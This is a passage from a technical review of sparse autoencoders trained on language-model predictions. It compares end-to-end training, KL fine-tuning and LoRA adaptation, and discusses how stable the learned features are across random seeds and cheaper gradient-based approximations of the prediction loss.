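| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

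At the first position, the purely end-to-end SAEs kept only 8% to 16% of the length, while the downstream SAEs kept 99% at layers 6 and 10 but 14% at layer 2.

The model can still work with such short vectors because each block begins with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying every coordinate by 0.31 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.31, so the block receives almost the same input. The only difference comes from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

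However, the block's output is not rescaled when it is added to the residual stream. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the next block adds a perpendicular vector of length 2, turning the residual stream by about 11 degrees. If the reconstruction has the right direction but only length 3.1, the same vector turns the stream by about 33 degrees. The following block normalises the result, so it receives a different input than in the original model. In effect, the outputs of the later blocks have about three times as much weight relative to the content of layer 6 as they did in the original model.

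The L1 penalty encourages shrinkage in both kinds of SAE. In a local SAE, shrinkage directly increases the ℓ2 error, while in an end-to-end SAE it raises the loss only by disturbing the balance between the reconstruction and what later blocks add to it. This may be why the shrinkage is greatest at layer 10, where only two layers remain, although the SAEs at the three layers also differed in other settings. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty to encourage shrinkage, so the extreme shrinkage could be specific to ReLU SAEs, although the KL loss wouldn't keep a TopK reconstruction at its original length either.

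Length explains only part of the difference. Rescaling the activations to a common length before comparing them greatly improved the end-to-end SAEs' explained variance at layer 6 and later, but they still did worse overall than the local SAE. Both kinds of end-to-end SAE also reproduced the activation's direction much less accurately than the local SAE did. However, the local SAE had the advantage of more active latents.

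### What the downstream loss repairs

Adding the downstream reconstruction loss reduced the error at later layers to almost exactly the local SAE's level, with only about half as many active latents. The error at layer 6 remained larger than the local SAE's, as expected, because the loss starts at the next layer. The reconstructions still had only 56% of the original length.

The later activations may be so close, despite the short reconstruction, because new errors in the later layers outweigh the one at layer 6. In that case, nothing unusual has happened. Alternatively, the later blocks may write back some of what the SAE left out. That would be a change in their behaviour, because nothing is missing in the original model for them to replace. The downstream loss would allow and even encourage this change, since the loss depends only on the total in the residual stream, regardless of which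 block contributed what.

The downstream loss also changed which directions the SAE learned. Braun and colleagues matched each end-to-end latent with the most similar direction in the local SAE. For the purely end-to-end SAE, the similarity was low on average, and one group of latents resembled nothing in the local dictionary. The downstream SAE's directions were much closer to the local ones on average, but one group of them was still very different.

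The second group might contain the properties that ℓ2 training overlooks, which would be the best outcome. It might also contain directions that exploit unusual behaviour in later layers. Cosine similarity can't distinguish these possibilities. The document-marker latents suggest that at least some of the difference is interpretable, though it isn't clear why the model would need 48 of them.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

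Braun and colleagues retrained each kind of SAE with a different random seed, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of text. L0 and CE loss hardly changed for any of them. Local and downstream SAEs learned similar directions in both runs, but purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones each time. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that many sets of latents can produce the same output distribution.

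Later work has shown that ordinary SAEs can depend heavily on the seed too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the ℓ2 error with the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared for SAEs trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

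These figures don't show that the end-to-end result is ordinary, because they depend heavily on the SAE design. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the design Braun and colleagues used, were more stable than TopK SAEs even at equal sparsity. Earlier studies of such SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across many training runs, with 96 seeds in their main experiment. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. All the SAEs in this table had 16,384 latents and reconstructed layer 7 of GPT-2:

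| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The local SAEs of Braun and colleagues were therefore of the most stable type known, and replacing the ℓ2 error with the KL divergence was enough to make their dictionaries change from seed to seed. The other differences between the two SAEs can't easily account for this. In both studies, SAEs with more active latents were less stable, and Paulo and Belrose found the same for larger dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports fewer matches between seeds in wider dictionaries: 92% with 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, although the widest SAEs also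 had twice as many active latents. The local SAE at layer 6 had more active latents and more live latents than the purely end-to-end one, and both differences should have made it less stable.

Incomplete training is a more serious alternative explanation. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 epochs, but the dictionaries from different seeds continued to grow more alike for over 1,000. An SAE can look fully trained while its directions still depend partly on the random seed. The purely end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small were still improving slightly when training stopped, whereas the local ones had levelled off, so longer training might reduce the difference in stability.

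Longer training probably wouldn't remove all the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended the training of their TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. Brzozowski and Chung attribute part of the instability in standard SAEs to the separate encoder and decoder weights, which give training extra freedom unrelated to the loss. Tying each latent's encoder and decoder weights made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more consistent between seeds. End-to-end SAEs have the same freedom, so tying their weights could make them more consistent too.

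### Is this kind of instability harmful?

In ordinary SAEs, the unstable latents, which change between seeds, have little effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off some stable latents with switching off four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still raised the next-token loss substantially more. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

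Together, the unstable directions occupied nearly the same part of the activation space for every seed, so the SAEs had divided up the same region in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial activations built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the directions they found in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

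Differences between seeds are probably a bigger problem for purely end-to-end SAEs. The KL loss rewards a latent only for its effect on the predictions, so there is little reason to expect that the most influential latents will recur across seeds and only the unimportant ones will vary. Braun and colleagues describe the dictionaries as quite different overall. A researcher who used one of them to explain a prediction might get a different explanation from an SAE trained with another seed, even if its CE loss were equally good.

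A milder interpretation is that two runs could find latents that are active on the same tokens and have the same effect on the output, but differ in components that don't affect it. If the components that do affect the output make up half of each direction's squared length, and the two directions match in those components but are unrelated in the rest, their cosine similarity will be about 0.5. They would then count as different latents under the usual threshold of 0.7. To test this, one could compare the texts on which latents from different seeds are active, or measure similarity with the predictive metric instead of the Euclidean one. The two dictionaries would be different accounts of how the model works only if the latents still failed to match.

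### Does optimising the measure spoil it?

These results provide a test of the Goodhart objection to end-to-end training. A local SAE isn't trained directly on CE loss, so a small increase in that loss shows that its reconstruction is accurate in the directions the model uses. An end-to-end SAE can lower the CE loss in other ways, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has captured what the original model computes.

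Purely end-to-end SAEs behave much as the objection predicts. They have better CE loss at the same L0, but they do worse on the things CE loss was supposed to indicate. Their reconstructions are short and point in less accurate directions, later activations drift away from the original ones, and the dictionary depends on the random seed. They also seem fitted to the exact errors that occurred in training, which would explain why Lee and Heimersheim found that KL divergence rises sharply for longer errors.

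Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation should account for as much of a network's performance as possible. This assumes that an SAE explains whatever performance it preserves. In the example of recall and copying, the reconstruction $(0, 2)$ preserves the prediction perfectly but explains it wrongly. The reply is therefore not enough to defend the purely end-to-end SAE, and Braun and colleagues in effect concede this by adding the downstream loss.

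The reply is much stronger with the downstream loss. The SAE trained with it kept most of the advantage in CE loss, its later activations were as close to the original ones as the local SAE's, and it learned similar directions from different seeds. But the training loss now includes the ℓ2 error at later layers, so that error is no longer an independent check either. The seed stability is better evidence because it was not a training target, but it shows only that the solution is reproducible, and an SAE could find the same wrong computational path with every seed.

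An independent check has to use a measure that neither loss includes, such as an interpretability benchmark. In Karvonen's experiments, end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on several of these benchmarks than other SAEs with similar CE loss. He suggests that the end-to-end SAEs may have found fundamentally different features, but also that correlated activations in each training batch may have caused the lower scores. The scores were lower even though his loss included the ℓ2 error at the SAE's own layer, which keeps the reconstruction close to the original activation.

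## Is a short fine-tuning stage enough?

End-to-end training needs extra passes through the language model at every step. To save compute, Karvonen trains an SAE as usual, on the ℓ2 error of shuffled activations, and adds the KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens. SAE training usually takes between 250 million and 5 billion tokens, so this last stage, called KL fine-tuning, makes up 0.5% to 10% of the total. He reports that fine-tuning removes 20% to 50% of the CE loss increase left by ℓ2 training.

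### Balancing the two terms

The fine-tuning loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\left(\text{MSE} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{D_{\text{KL}} + 10^{-8}},$$

where MSE is the average ℓ2 error over the batch and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. The weight $\alpha$ is needed because the two terms have very different sizes. Karvonen found that their ratio varied from about 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether he normalised the activations. Braun and colleagues set their loss weights by hand, while he recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch.

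Suppose a batch has an ℓ2 error of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Then $\alpha$ is 100, and both terms and the loss equal 2.0. Suppose a change to the SAE would raise the ℓ2 error by 1%, to 2.02, and lower the KL divergence by 5%, to 0.019. With $\alpha$ still at 100, the loss would fall to $\tfrac12(2.02 + 1.90) = 1.96$, so training pushes the SAE towards the change. Because the two terms are balanced, a 1% cut in either quantity lowers the loss by the same amount.

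The optimiser has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise $\alpha D_{\text{KL}}$ would equal the MSE, and the KL divergence would drop out of the loss. The balancing also makes the recorded loss uninformative. If the next batch had an ℓ2 error of 2.02 and a KL divergence of 0.019, $\alpha$ would rise to about 106 and the loss would be 2.02, so training would appear to have got worse.

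The total loss stays on the scale of the original ℓ2 loss, so settings chosen for the first stage should still work in the second. This matters most for ReLU SAEs, whose L1 penalty must stay in proportion to the rest of the loss. The number of active latents still drifted somewhat, so Karvonen added a correction that raises the penalty by 0.1% per step when too many latents are active and lowers it by 0.1% when too few are.

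### Comparison with full end-to-end training

On Gemma-2-2B, the two-stage method matched or beat full end-to-end training except with 20 active latents. With 160, it also improved on ℓ2 training, which full end-to-end training did not. On Pythia-160M, which Karvonen tested only with 80 active latents, it did slightly better than full end-to-end training. The Gemma SAE with 20 active latents had not converged by the end of the fine-tuning stage. Karvonen suggests that very sparse SAEs may need more fine-tuning data or a different learning rate. Another possible reason is that an SAE with so few active latents has to leave out a lot, and the ℓ2 stage largely determines what it leaves out before the KL divergence is added to the loss.

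The two-stage method took about half as long as full end-to-end training, and almost all of that time went on the ℓ2 stage. If full end-to-end training takes 100 hours, the two-stage method takes about 50, with 45 for the ℓ2 stage on the first 95% of the tokens and 5 for the KL stage on the rest. ℓ2 training on all the tokens would take about 47 hours, so the KL stage adds only about 3. Karvonen estimates that the saving over full end-to-end training can exceed 90% for larger language models, or when several SAEs share the same stored activations.

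He claims that fine-tuning matches a baseline whose loss keeps an ℓ2 term at the SAE's own layer. The losses Braun and colleagues used have no such term, so his experiments don't show that fine-tuning matches their purely end-to-end SAEs or the ones they trained with the downstream loss.

Karvonen used 500 million tokens in total, while the end-to-end runs of Chen and colleagues used 2 to 4 billion and were possibly still improving when they stopped. Full end-to-end training might therefore outperform a short fine-tuning stage if given more training tokens. Karvonen also kept the learning rate constant in this comparison, although he found elsewhere that reducing it to zero during fine-tuning was important. Both methods might have done better with that schedule.

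The ℓ2 term seems to make little difference to the predictions during fine-tuning. Karvonen writes that combining KL divergence with ℓ2 error is more effective than using KL divergence alone, but in his test mentioned earlier, the two gave virtually the same validation loss. The combination was more effective only in that its ℓ2 error was much lower. That is still a good reason to keep the ℓ2 term, since it barely affects validation loss.

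### Adapting the language model instead

Chen and colleagues reduce the same loss by keeping a trained SAE fixed and adjusting the language model around it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune large models by training few parameters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a correction $AB$ to add to it, where $A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ only $r$ rows. A matrix with 2,304 rows and columns has 5.3 million entries, but a correction with $r = 16$ has only about 74,000. Their training loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the adapted model with the SAE spliced in.

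The experiments tested the method on Gemma Scope, a public suite of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. Training on 15 million tokens reduced the CE loss increase by 30% to 55%, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. The percentage reduction was larger for sparser SAEs and larger models, possibly because those had more loss to recover. The experiments adapted only the layers after the SAE. Changing earlier layers would alter the activations the SAE receives, and with a JumpReLU encoder this could change how many latents are active.

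The method is also faster than end-to-end training, which took 3 to 20 times as long to reach the same CE loss on Gemma-2-2B and 2 to 10 times as long on Llama-3.2-1B. On Gemma, end-to-end training also needed about 130 times as many backward passes through the model, because it trained on 2 billion tokens instead of 15 million.

Adaptation is especially useful when researchers splice in several SAEs at once, for example to trace how latents in one layer affect those in another, because the SAEs' errors compound. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the CE loss from 7.83 nats to 2.78. With three, it reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45, which is lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adaptation.

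One objection to adapting the model is that researchers want to explain the original. Suppose the SAE drops a person's profession from the vector at the surname, and the adapted next layer learns to infer it from other words in the text. The predictions recover, but a researcher who traces the computation will find a step that was unnecessary in the original model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some applications may not allow changes to the model. They reply that inserting an SAE already alters the computation, and that adaptation brings the combination closer to the original.

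Some evidence supports this reply. Over 500,000 tokens, the activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's with adaptation than without it. With the SAE removed, the adapted models also scored about as well as the originals on general benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemma-2-2B went from 49.3% to 50.0% and Gemma-2-9B from 70.0% to 68.8%. These results suggest that the changes are small on average, but they don't rule out the kind of substitution in the example, because a layer that correctly restores missing information also brings later activations closer to the original.

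The effect of adaptation also varied a lot around the average, and CE loss got worse on 37% of tokens. On some of these tokens, the SAE's error may have happened to favour the correct answer before adaptation, so moving back towards the original model's predictions would raise the loss. Measuring the change in KL divergence for each token would show how many predictions moved further from the original model's.

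On one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with 80 active latents, Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE gave slightly better results than adapting every layer of the model, and much better results than adapting only the layers after the SAE. His adapters used $r = 16$, and Chen and colleagues found that larger values of $r$ reliably lowered the loss, so a larger adapter might have done as well as fine-tuning the SAE. Even then, fine-tuning the SAE would be the better choice for most interpretability work because it doesn't change the model.

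### One easily corrected error?

The success of these different methods led Karvonen to suggest that ℓ2 training leaves a common, easily corrected source of error. One piece of evidence is his finding that fine-tuning the SAE with rank-2 LoRA corrections still gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. For an SAE with 65,536 latents and a 2,304-dimensional activation, such a correction to the decoder has about 136,000 trainable parameters, compared with 151 million in the decoder. The changes it makes to the decoder directions all lie in the same two-dimensional plane.

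In another test, he left the SAE unchanged and passed its output through a small trained adapter before returning it to the model. One version was a low-rank linear map, $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, and the other was a small neural network. Each recovered about 60% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found something similar when adapting the language model. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

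When Karvonen fine-tuned an SAE and then trained an adapter on its output, the adapter brought almost no further improvement. He takes this as a sign that the two methods correct the same error.

For the linear adapter, though, this result was almost guaranteed. Applying the map to the reconstruction gives

$$(I + UV)\,\hat{x} = (I+UV)\,b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(I + UV)\,d_i ,$$

which is the output of an SAE with the same latent values and slightly different decoder directions. Full fine-tuning can already make any such change to the decoder, so a well fine-tuned SAE should leave little for the adapter to improve. The neural network adapter is better evidence, because a change to the decoder can't reproduce everything it does. Even so, both adapters see only the reconstruction. Neither can recover information that the SAE has lost completely, so they may fail to add up because they reach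 the same limit rather than because they correct the same error.

The source of the error is harder to identify than its size. Strengthening the directions to which the model is sensitive, as the linear adapter might, would not help if the model were equally sensitive to them at every token. Once ℓ2 training has found the best decoder for a given set of latent values, the remaining errors have no linear relation to those values, because otherwise adjusting the decoder would reduce the error further. Any linear correction therefore increases the average of $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ or leaves it unchanged, for every fixed matrix $G$. A fixed metric can change which latents an SAE should learn, but it does not change the best decoder for latents already chosen.

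The adapter's success must therefore have another cause. The sensitivity $G$ at each token may be related to the latents, so that a correction helps on sensitive tokens and does little harm on the others. Errors at different positions may reinforce each other, or the errors may be too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate. The ℓ2 stage may also have ended before reaching the best decoder. Training the same adapter on the ℓ2 error for the same number of tokens would test this last possibility. If that also lowered the CE loss substantially, it would show that part of the gain came from unfinished training.

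Whatever its source, this error accounts for only part of the increase in CE loss. If full fine-tuning removes 20% to 50% of the increase, a rank-2 correction that captures a little over half of that improvement removes roughly 10% to 25%. Even after full fine-tuning, 50% to 80% of the increase remains, and the simple corrections do little to explain its cause.

### How much do the latents change?

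The linear adapter is the clearest case because it does not change the encoder. Each latent still activates on the same tokens with the same values, and only the vector it adds to the reconstruction changes. About 60% of the gain is therefore available without changing what the latents respond to, so a description based on the texts that activate a latent would remain exactly as accurate.

Full fine-tuning can change the encoder too. Karvonen measured the cosine similarity between each SAE's weights before and after fine-tuning, for TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In three of the four cases, the decoder, which determines what the latents write into the residual stream, changed more than the encoder. In the smaller ReLU SAE, the encoder changed more, and Karvonen suggests that dictionary size affects how the weights adapt.

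However, an SAE's behaviour can change even when its weights stay similar. In a TopK SAE, a slight change to the encoder can swap two latents that were almost tied for the last active place. Small changes to the decoder can also greatly improve the predictions without giving the latents more meaningful directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with baselines that keep some of their weights at random values. When the decoder directions could move slightly from those values, these baselines closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on CE loss and KL divergence, and sometimes did better. KL fine-tuning could likewise improve the predictions without making the latents' directions more meaningful.

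Whether a short stage is enough depends on the goal of end-to-end training. If the goal is a lower CE loss, a short stage gives most or all of the benefit in Karvonen's experiments, except for very sparse SAEs. But Braun and colleagues also wanted the predictive loss to determine which features the SAE learns, and a fine-tuned SAE's latents come largely from ℓ2 training. For example, the local SAE wasted 593 latents at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, and a slight rotation of the decoder would be unlikely to make them more useful.

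### Use in released SAE suites

Google DeepMind partly adopted the method. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a large public suite of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained the SAEs on the ℓ2 error and then fine-tuned "a select few" with a version of Karvonen's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}}{1+\beta}.$$

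The weight $\alpha$ equalises the two terms as before, and $\beta$ sets how much the KL divergence counts relative to the ℓ2 error. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's loss, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary ℓ2 training. With $\beta = 3$, a 1% cut in the KL divergence would lower the loss as much as a 3% cut in the ℓ2 error. They state explicitly that they treat $\alpha$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

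McDougall and colleagues do not report separate results for the fine-tuned SAEs, so the release adds no evidence on whether the stage helped. These SAEs are also not easy to find. Google's download page for one of the models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, groups the SAEs by the part of the network they reconstruct and lists no separate set with KL fine-tuning.

The SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models follow the older approach. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes TopK SAEs for every layer of seven models. They are trained to reconstruct activations, with a small additional loss that reduces the number of latents that never activate. The paper describes no training stage based on the model's predictions.

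The compute required may be one reason. A stage that is short for one SAE becomes long for a whole suite, because each SAE needs its own passes through the language model. *Qwen-Scope* has two SAEs for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, or 128 in all. Fine-tuning each on 25 million tokens would require processing 3.2 billion tokens with an SAE spliced in, whereas one ordinary pass over a text provides activations for all 64 layers. Developers could reduce this by fine-tuning only the most-used SAEs, or by letting users do it themselves. Karvonen fine-tuned the SAEs published with SAEBench in this way, using 15 million tokens for each.

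*ScopeSAE* (2026) tests a simpler version of the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It fine-tunes only the decoder, on about 20 million tokens after an ℓ2 stage of about 100 million. The loss is the ℓ2 error, divided by the squared length of the activation, plus 0.1 times the KL divergence. Because the encoder is frozen, every latent keeps its activations, as with the linear adapter. But with the weight fixed at 0.1, the balance between the two terms depends on their sizes. If the normalised ℓ2 error were 0.2 and the KL divergence 0.1 nats, the KL term would contribute only about 5% of the loss, compared with half under Karvonen's balancing.

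## Can a cheaper loss approximate predictive discrepancy?

End-to-end training and KL fine-tuning both run the language model's later layers at every SAE step to measure how much the current reconstruction harms the predictions. A loss that needs less compute could stay at the SAE's own layer and weight each error $\delta$ by its likely effect on the predictions, approximated as $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\,\delta$. However, the matrix $G$ changes from token to token, and in GPT-2 small it has about 590,000 entries per token, while the activation has 768. A random estimate avoids storing $G$ and needs only one extra vector per token.

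### One stored gradient per token

Run the model on a text and, at some position, draw a token $y$ from the model's own distribution $p$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\ln p_y$ with respect to the activation. Since $\ln p_y = z_y - A(z)$ and the derivatives of $A$ are the probabilities,

$$g = J^\top (e_y - p),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in place $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Over many draws, $e_y - p$ averages to zero and its covariance is $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which is the matrix $\Sigma$ from the formula for $G$. Hence

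$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[(g^\top\delta)^2\big] = \delta^\top J^\top\, \mathbb{E}_y\big[(e_y-p)(e_y-p)^\top\big]\, J\,\delta = \delta^\top J^\top \Sigma J\,\delta = \delta^\top G\,\delta .$$

In the earlier model with two output tokens, the gradient at $h = (0,0)$ is $(1,0)$ if the sampled token is the first and $(-1,0)$ if it is the second. For the error $(0.5, 0)$, the squared dot product of the gradient and the error is 0.25 in both cases, and half of that is the 0.125 nats from the quadratic formula. For the error $(0, 0.5)$, the squared dot product is zero.

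In a transformer, an error at one position also affects predictions at later positions. We can include these effects by sampling a token independently from the model's prediction at every position, leaving the input text unchanged, and backpropagating the sum of the sampled tokens' log-probabilities. One backward pass gives a gradient $g_t$ for every position $t$. Because the samples are independent, the cross terms between different predictions average to zero, and the expected square of $\sum_t g_t^\top \delta_t$ is, to second order, twice the total KL divergence over the text.

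The gradients don't depend on the SAE, so a researcher could compute them once, store each one beside its activation, and shuffle the pairs as in local training. With shuffled pairs, the loss squares $g_t^\top\delta_t$ separately for each token. It therefore leaves out how errors at different positions reinforce or cancel each other, but it still includes each error's own effect on later predictions.

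Karvonen counts a backward pass as two forward passes. For an SAE at a middle layer, the backward pass can stop halfway, so collecting activations and gradients takes the compute of two forward passes. This is four times the half pass needed for activations alone, however many SAEs share the data. For six end-to-end SAEs, he estimated up to 48 times. Storage doubles, and each SAE step needs only one more inner product per token.

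### Why the token has to come from the model

It would be simpler to use the token that actually comes next in the text, since its gradient is just that of the ordinary CE loss, apart from the sign. But if the actual next tokens follow a distribution $r$, the average becomes

$$\delta^\top J^\top\big[\,\text{diag}(r) - rr^\top + (r-p)(r-p)^\top\big]J\,\delta ,$$

which reduces to $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ when $r = p$. Statisticians call the matrix built from observed outcomes the empirical Fisher matrix. It gives extra weight to contexts where the text surprises the model. In the two-token model at $h = (2,0)$, the first token has probability 0.982. If both tokens were in fact equally likely there, the actual-token version would overstate the cost of the error $(0.5,0)$ about 27 times.

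The two versions would agree for a model that predicted text perfectly, so they should differ less for strong models than for GPT-2 small. There is little reason to accept the difference, though, because the forward pass already provides the probabilities needed to sample a token. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) makes the same distinction for another matrix, the Fisher information of the SAE's own probabilistic model, which does not involve the language model's output.

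### Where the estimate could fail

The most serious limit is that the stored gradient describes sensitivity only at the original activation, so this method, like the quadratic formula, may be inaccurate for large errors. Gradients taken partway between the activation and the reconstruction might be more accurate, but they would depend on the current SAE, so researchers could not store them in advance.

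Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random errors to GPT-2's activations and compared the change in CE loss with two predictors, the error's length and the size of its inner product with the loss gradient. Length correlated only weakly with the change, and errors of the same length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction. The inner product was the better predictor overall, especially at later layers and for small errors. They expected SAE errors to be near the small end of the range they tested, but warned that activation plateaus may be so flat that the local gradient gives no information about larger changes. They tested a linear approximation to the change in CE loss, so their results support the quadratic formula for KL divergence only indirectly.

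The second problem is noise. At $h = (2,0)$ in the two-token model, 98% of draws give a squared product close to zero for the error $(0.5,0)$, and the other 2% give about 55 times the average. Large batches would reduce the noise, and so would taking several draws per token. Those draws can share a forward pass, but each needs its own backward pass.

Finally, the loss leaves some directions entirely free. An error that has no local effect on the output costs nothing at any length, and the SAE could then return a reconstruction far from the original activation, where neither the stored gradient nor the model's usual computation applies. A small ℓ2 term would limit this:

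$$\mathcal{L} = (g^\top\delta)^2 + \varepsilon\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

Its expected value is $\delta^\top(G + \varepsilon I)\,\delta$, so it penalizes errors in every direction with a weight of at least $\varepsilon$. The right $\varepsilon$ has to be found by experiment. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the loss is ordinary ℓ2 training with some noise added. Karvonen's fine-tuning suggests that an ℓ2 term need not harm the predictions much. His method also suggests using the sampled-gradient loss after an ℓ2 stage has made the errors as small as it can.

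### Fixed, diagonal and low-rank versions

A researcher could avoid the noise by averaging $G$ over many tokens and using the same matrix $M$ for all of them. This needs no new training method, because if $M = L^\top L$, then $\delta^\top M\,\delta = \|L\delta\|_2^2$, so multiplying every activation by $L$ and training on the ordinary ℓ2 error minimises the weighted error. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly proves, for image-generating models, that an invertible linear change to the SAE's inputs is equivalent to a change in the reconstruction metric. Whitening is another example, although its metric is based on the variance of the activations and ignores the output. However, a fixed $M$ captures only the sensitivity that all contexts share, as the "father" and "mother" example showed.

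Keeping only the diagonal of $G$ reduces the metric to one weight per coordinate, but it can miss the structure altogether. Suppose the output depends only on $h_1 - h_2$, with

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The error $(0.5, 0.5)$ then has a weighted square of 0, and $(0.5, -0.5)$ has a weighted square of 1. The diagonal of $G$ is the identity, so the diagonal loss is 0.5 for both errors, the same as the ℓ2 loss. There is little reason to expect a language model's sensitivity to align with single coordinates of the residual stream, so this kind of failure could be common.

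One can also keep the full Jacobian and approximate at the logits, by replacing $\Sigma$ with $\text{diag}(p)$. This replaces the variance of the logit shifts with their mean square, so the loss would wrongly penalise adding the same number to every logit.

Low-rank versions keep several directions for each token. Because $G = \sum_v p_v\, g_v g_v^\top$, where $g_v$ is the gradient of $\ln p_v$, using only the ten most likely tokens gives an approximation of rank ten. This approximation has no sampling noise, but it always underestimates the loss given by the full $G$ and doesn't penalize errors in the missing directions. It also covers the prediction at only one position unless the researcher runs more backward passes for later positions. Wang and colleagues measured effective ranks in GPT-2 small that correspond to roughly 15 to 130 directions, so an accurate low-rank version might need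 dozens of vectors per token, whereas the sampled gradient needs only one and its errors average out.

### Gradients in the choice of latents

No published study seems to have trained an SAE on the sampled-gradient loss or on another estimate of $\delta^\top G\,\delta$. Zaher and colleagues, who named the objective-metric mismatch, leave an objective based on the model's predictive geometry to future work. But researchers have used gradients in SAE training in other ways.

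The best-tested method is the Gradient SAE of Olmo and colleagues, which changes how a TopK SAE chooses its active latents. Let $g^*$ be the gradient of the CE loss on the actual next token, $c_i$ the value of latent $i$ before selection, and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores

$$c_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i^\top g^*|\big).$$

The product $c_i\,|d_i^\top g^*|$ estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. With $\beta = 10^5$, the value used for GPT-2 small, a latent with $c_i = 2$ and $|d_i^\top g^*| = 10^{-5}$ scores 4. A latent with $c_i = 1$ and $|d_i^\top g^*| = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ scores 6, so it ranks higher despite its smaller activation. The gradient affects only which latents are selected, and the selected latents keep their original values.

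The training loss is still the ℓ2 error. Only the selected latents receive updates, so the SAE learns to reconstruct activations from directions with a large estimated effect. Olmo and colleagues say they kept the gradients out of the loss because including them tended to be unstable and compute-intensive. The sampled-gradient proposal may have the same problems, though Olmo and colleagues do not report which gradient losses they tried.

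They trained their main SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 small on about 14 million tokens, far fewer than the other studies used. At equal sparsity, the Gradient SAEs had about the same ℓ2 error as TopK SAEs and raised the CE loss slightly less. This CE advantage was clearest when more latents were active, and it also appeared in larger versions of GPT-2. With 32 active latents, 34% of the Gradient SAE's latents were inactive, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. Making $\beta$ too large worsened both ℓ2 error and CE loss.

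The effect on steering was much larger. Olmo and colleagues multiplied each latent's direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it should make more likely, then added the direction to activations in arbitrary contexts. On average, Gradient SAE latents raised the probability of those tokens more than five times as much as TopK latents did, with less effect on other tokens. Most of the difference arose because fewer Gradient latents had no effect. But this test favours latents that act directly on the output, and could miss one that affects the output only through later layers. Three human raters, who did not know which SAE each latent came from, found the Gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable and the end-to-end ones slightly less so.

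The Gradient SAE's directions were also closer to their nearest neighbours than the other SAEs' directions were to theirs, whereas Braun and colleagues had found the opposite for end-to-end training. The loss was most sensitive to the directions that were closest together. Olmo and colleagues suggest that the SAE devotes more latents to influential directions, but they could not tell whether this makes feature splitting worse.

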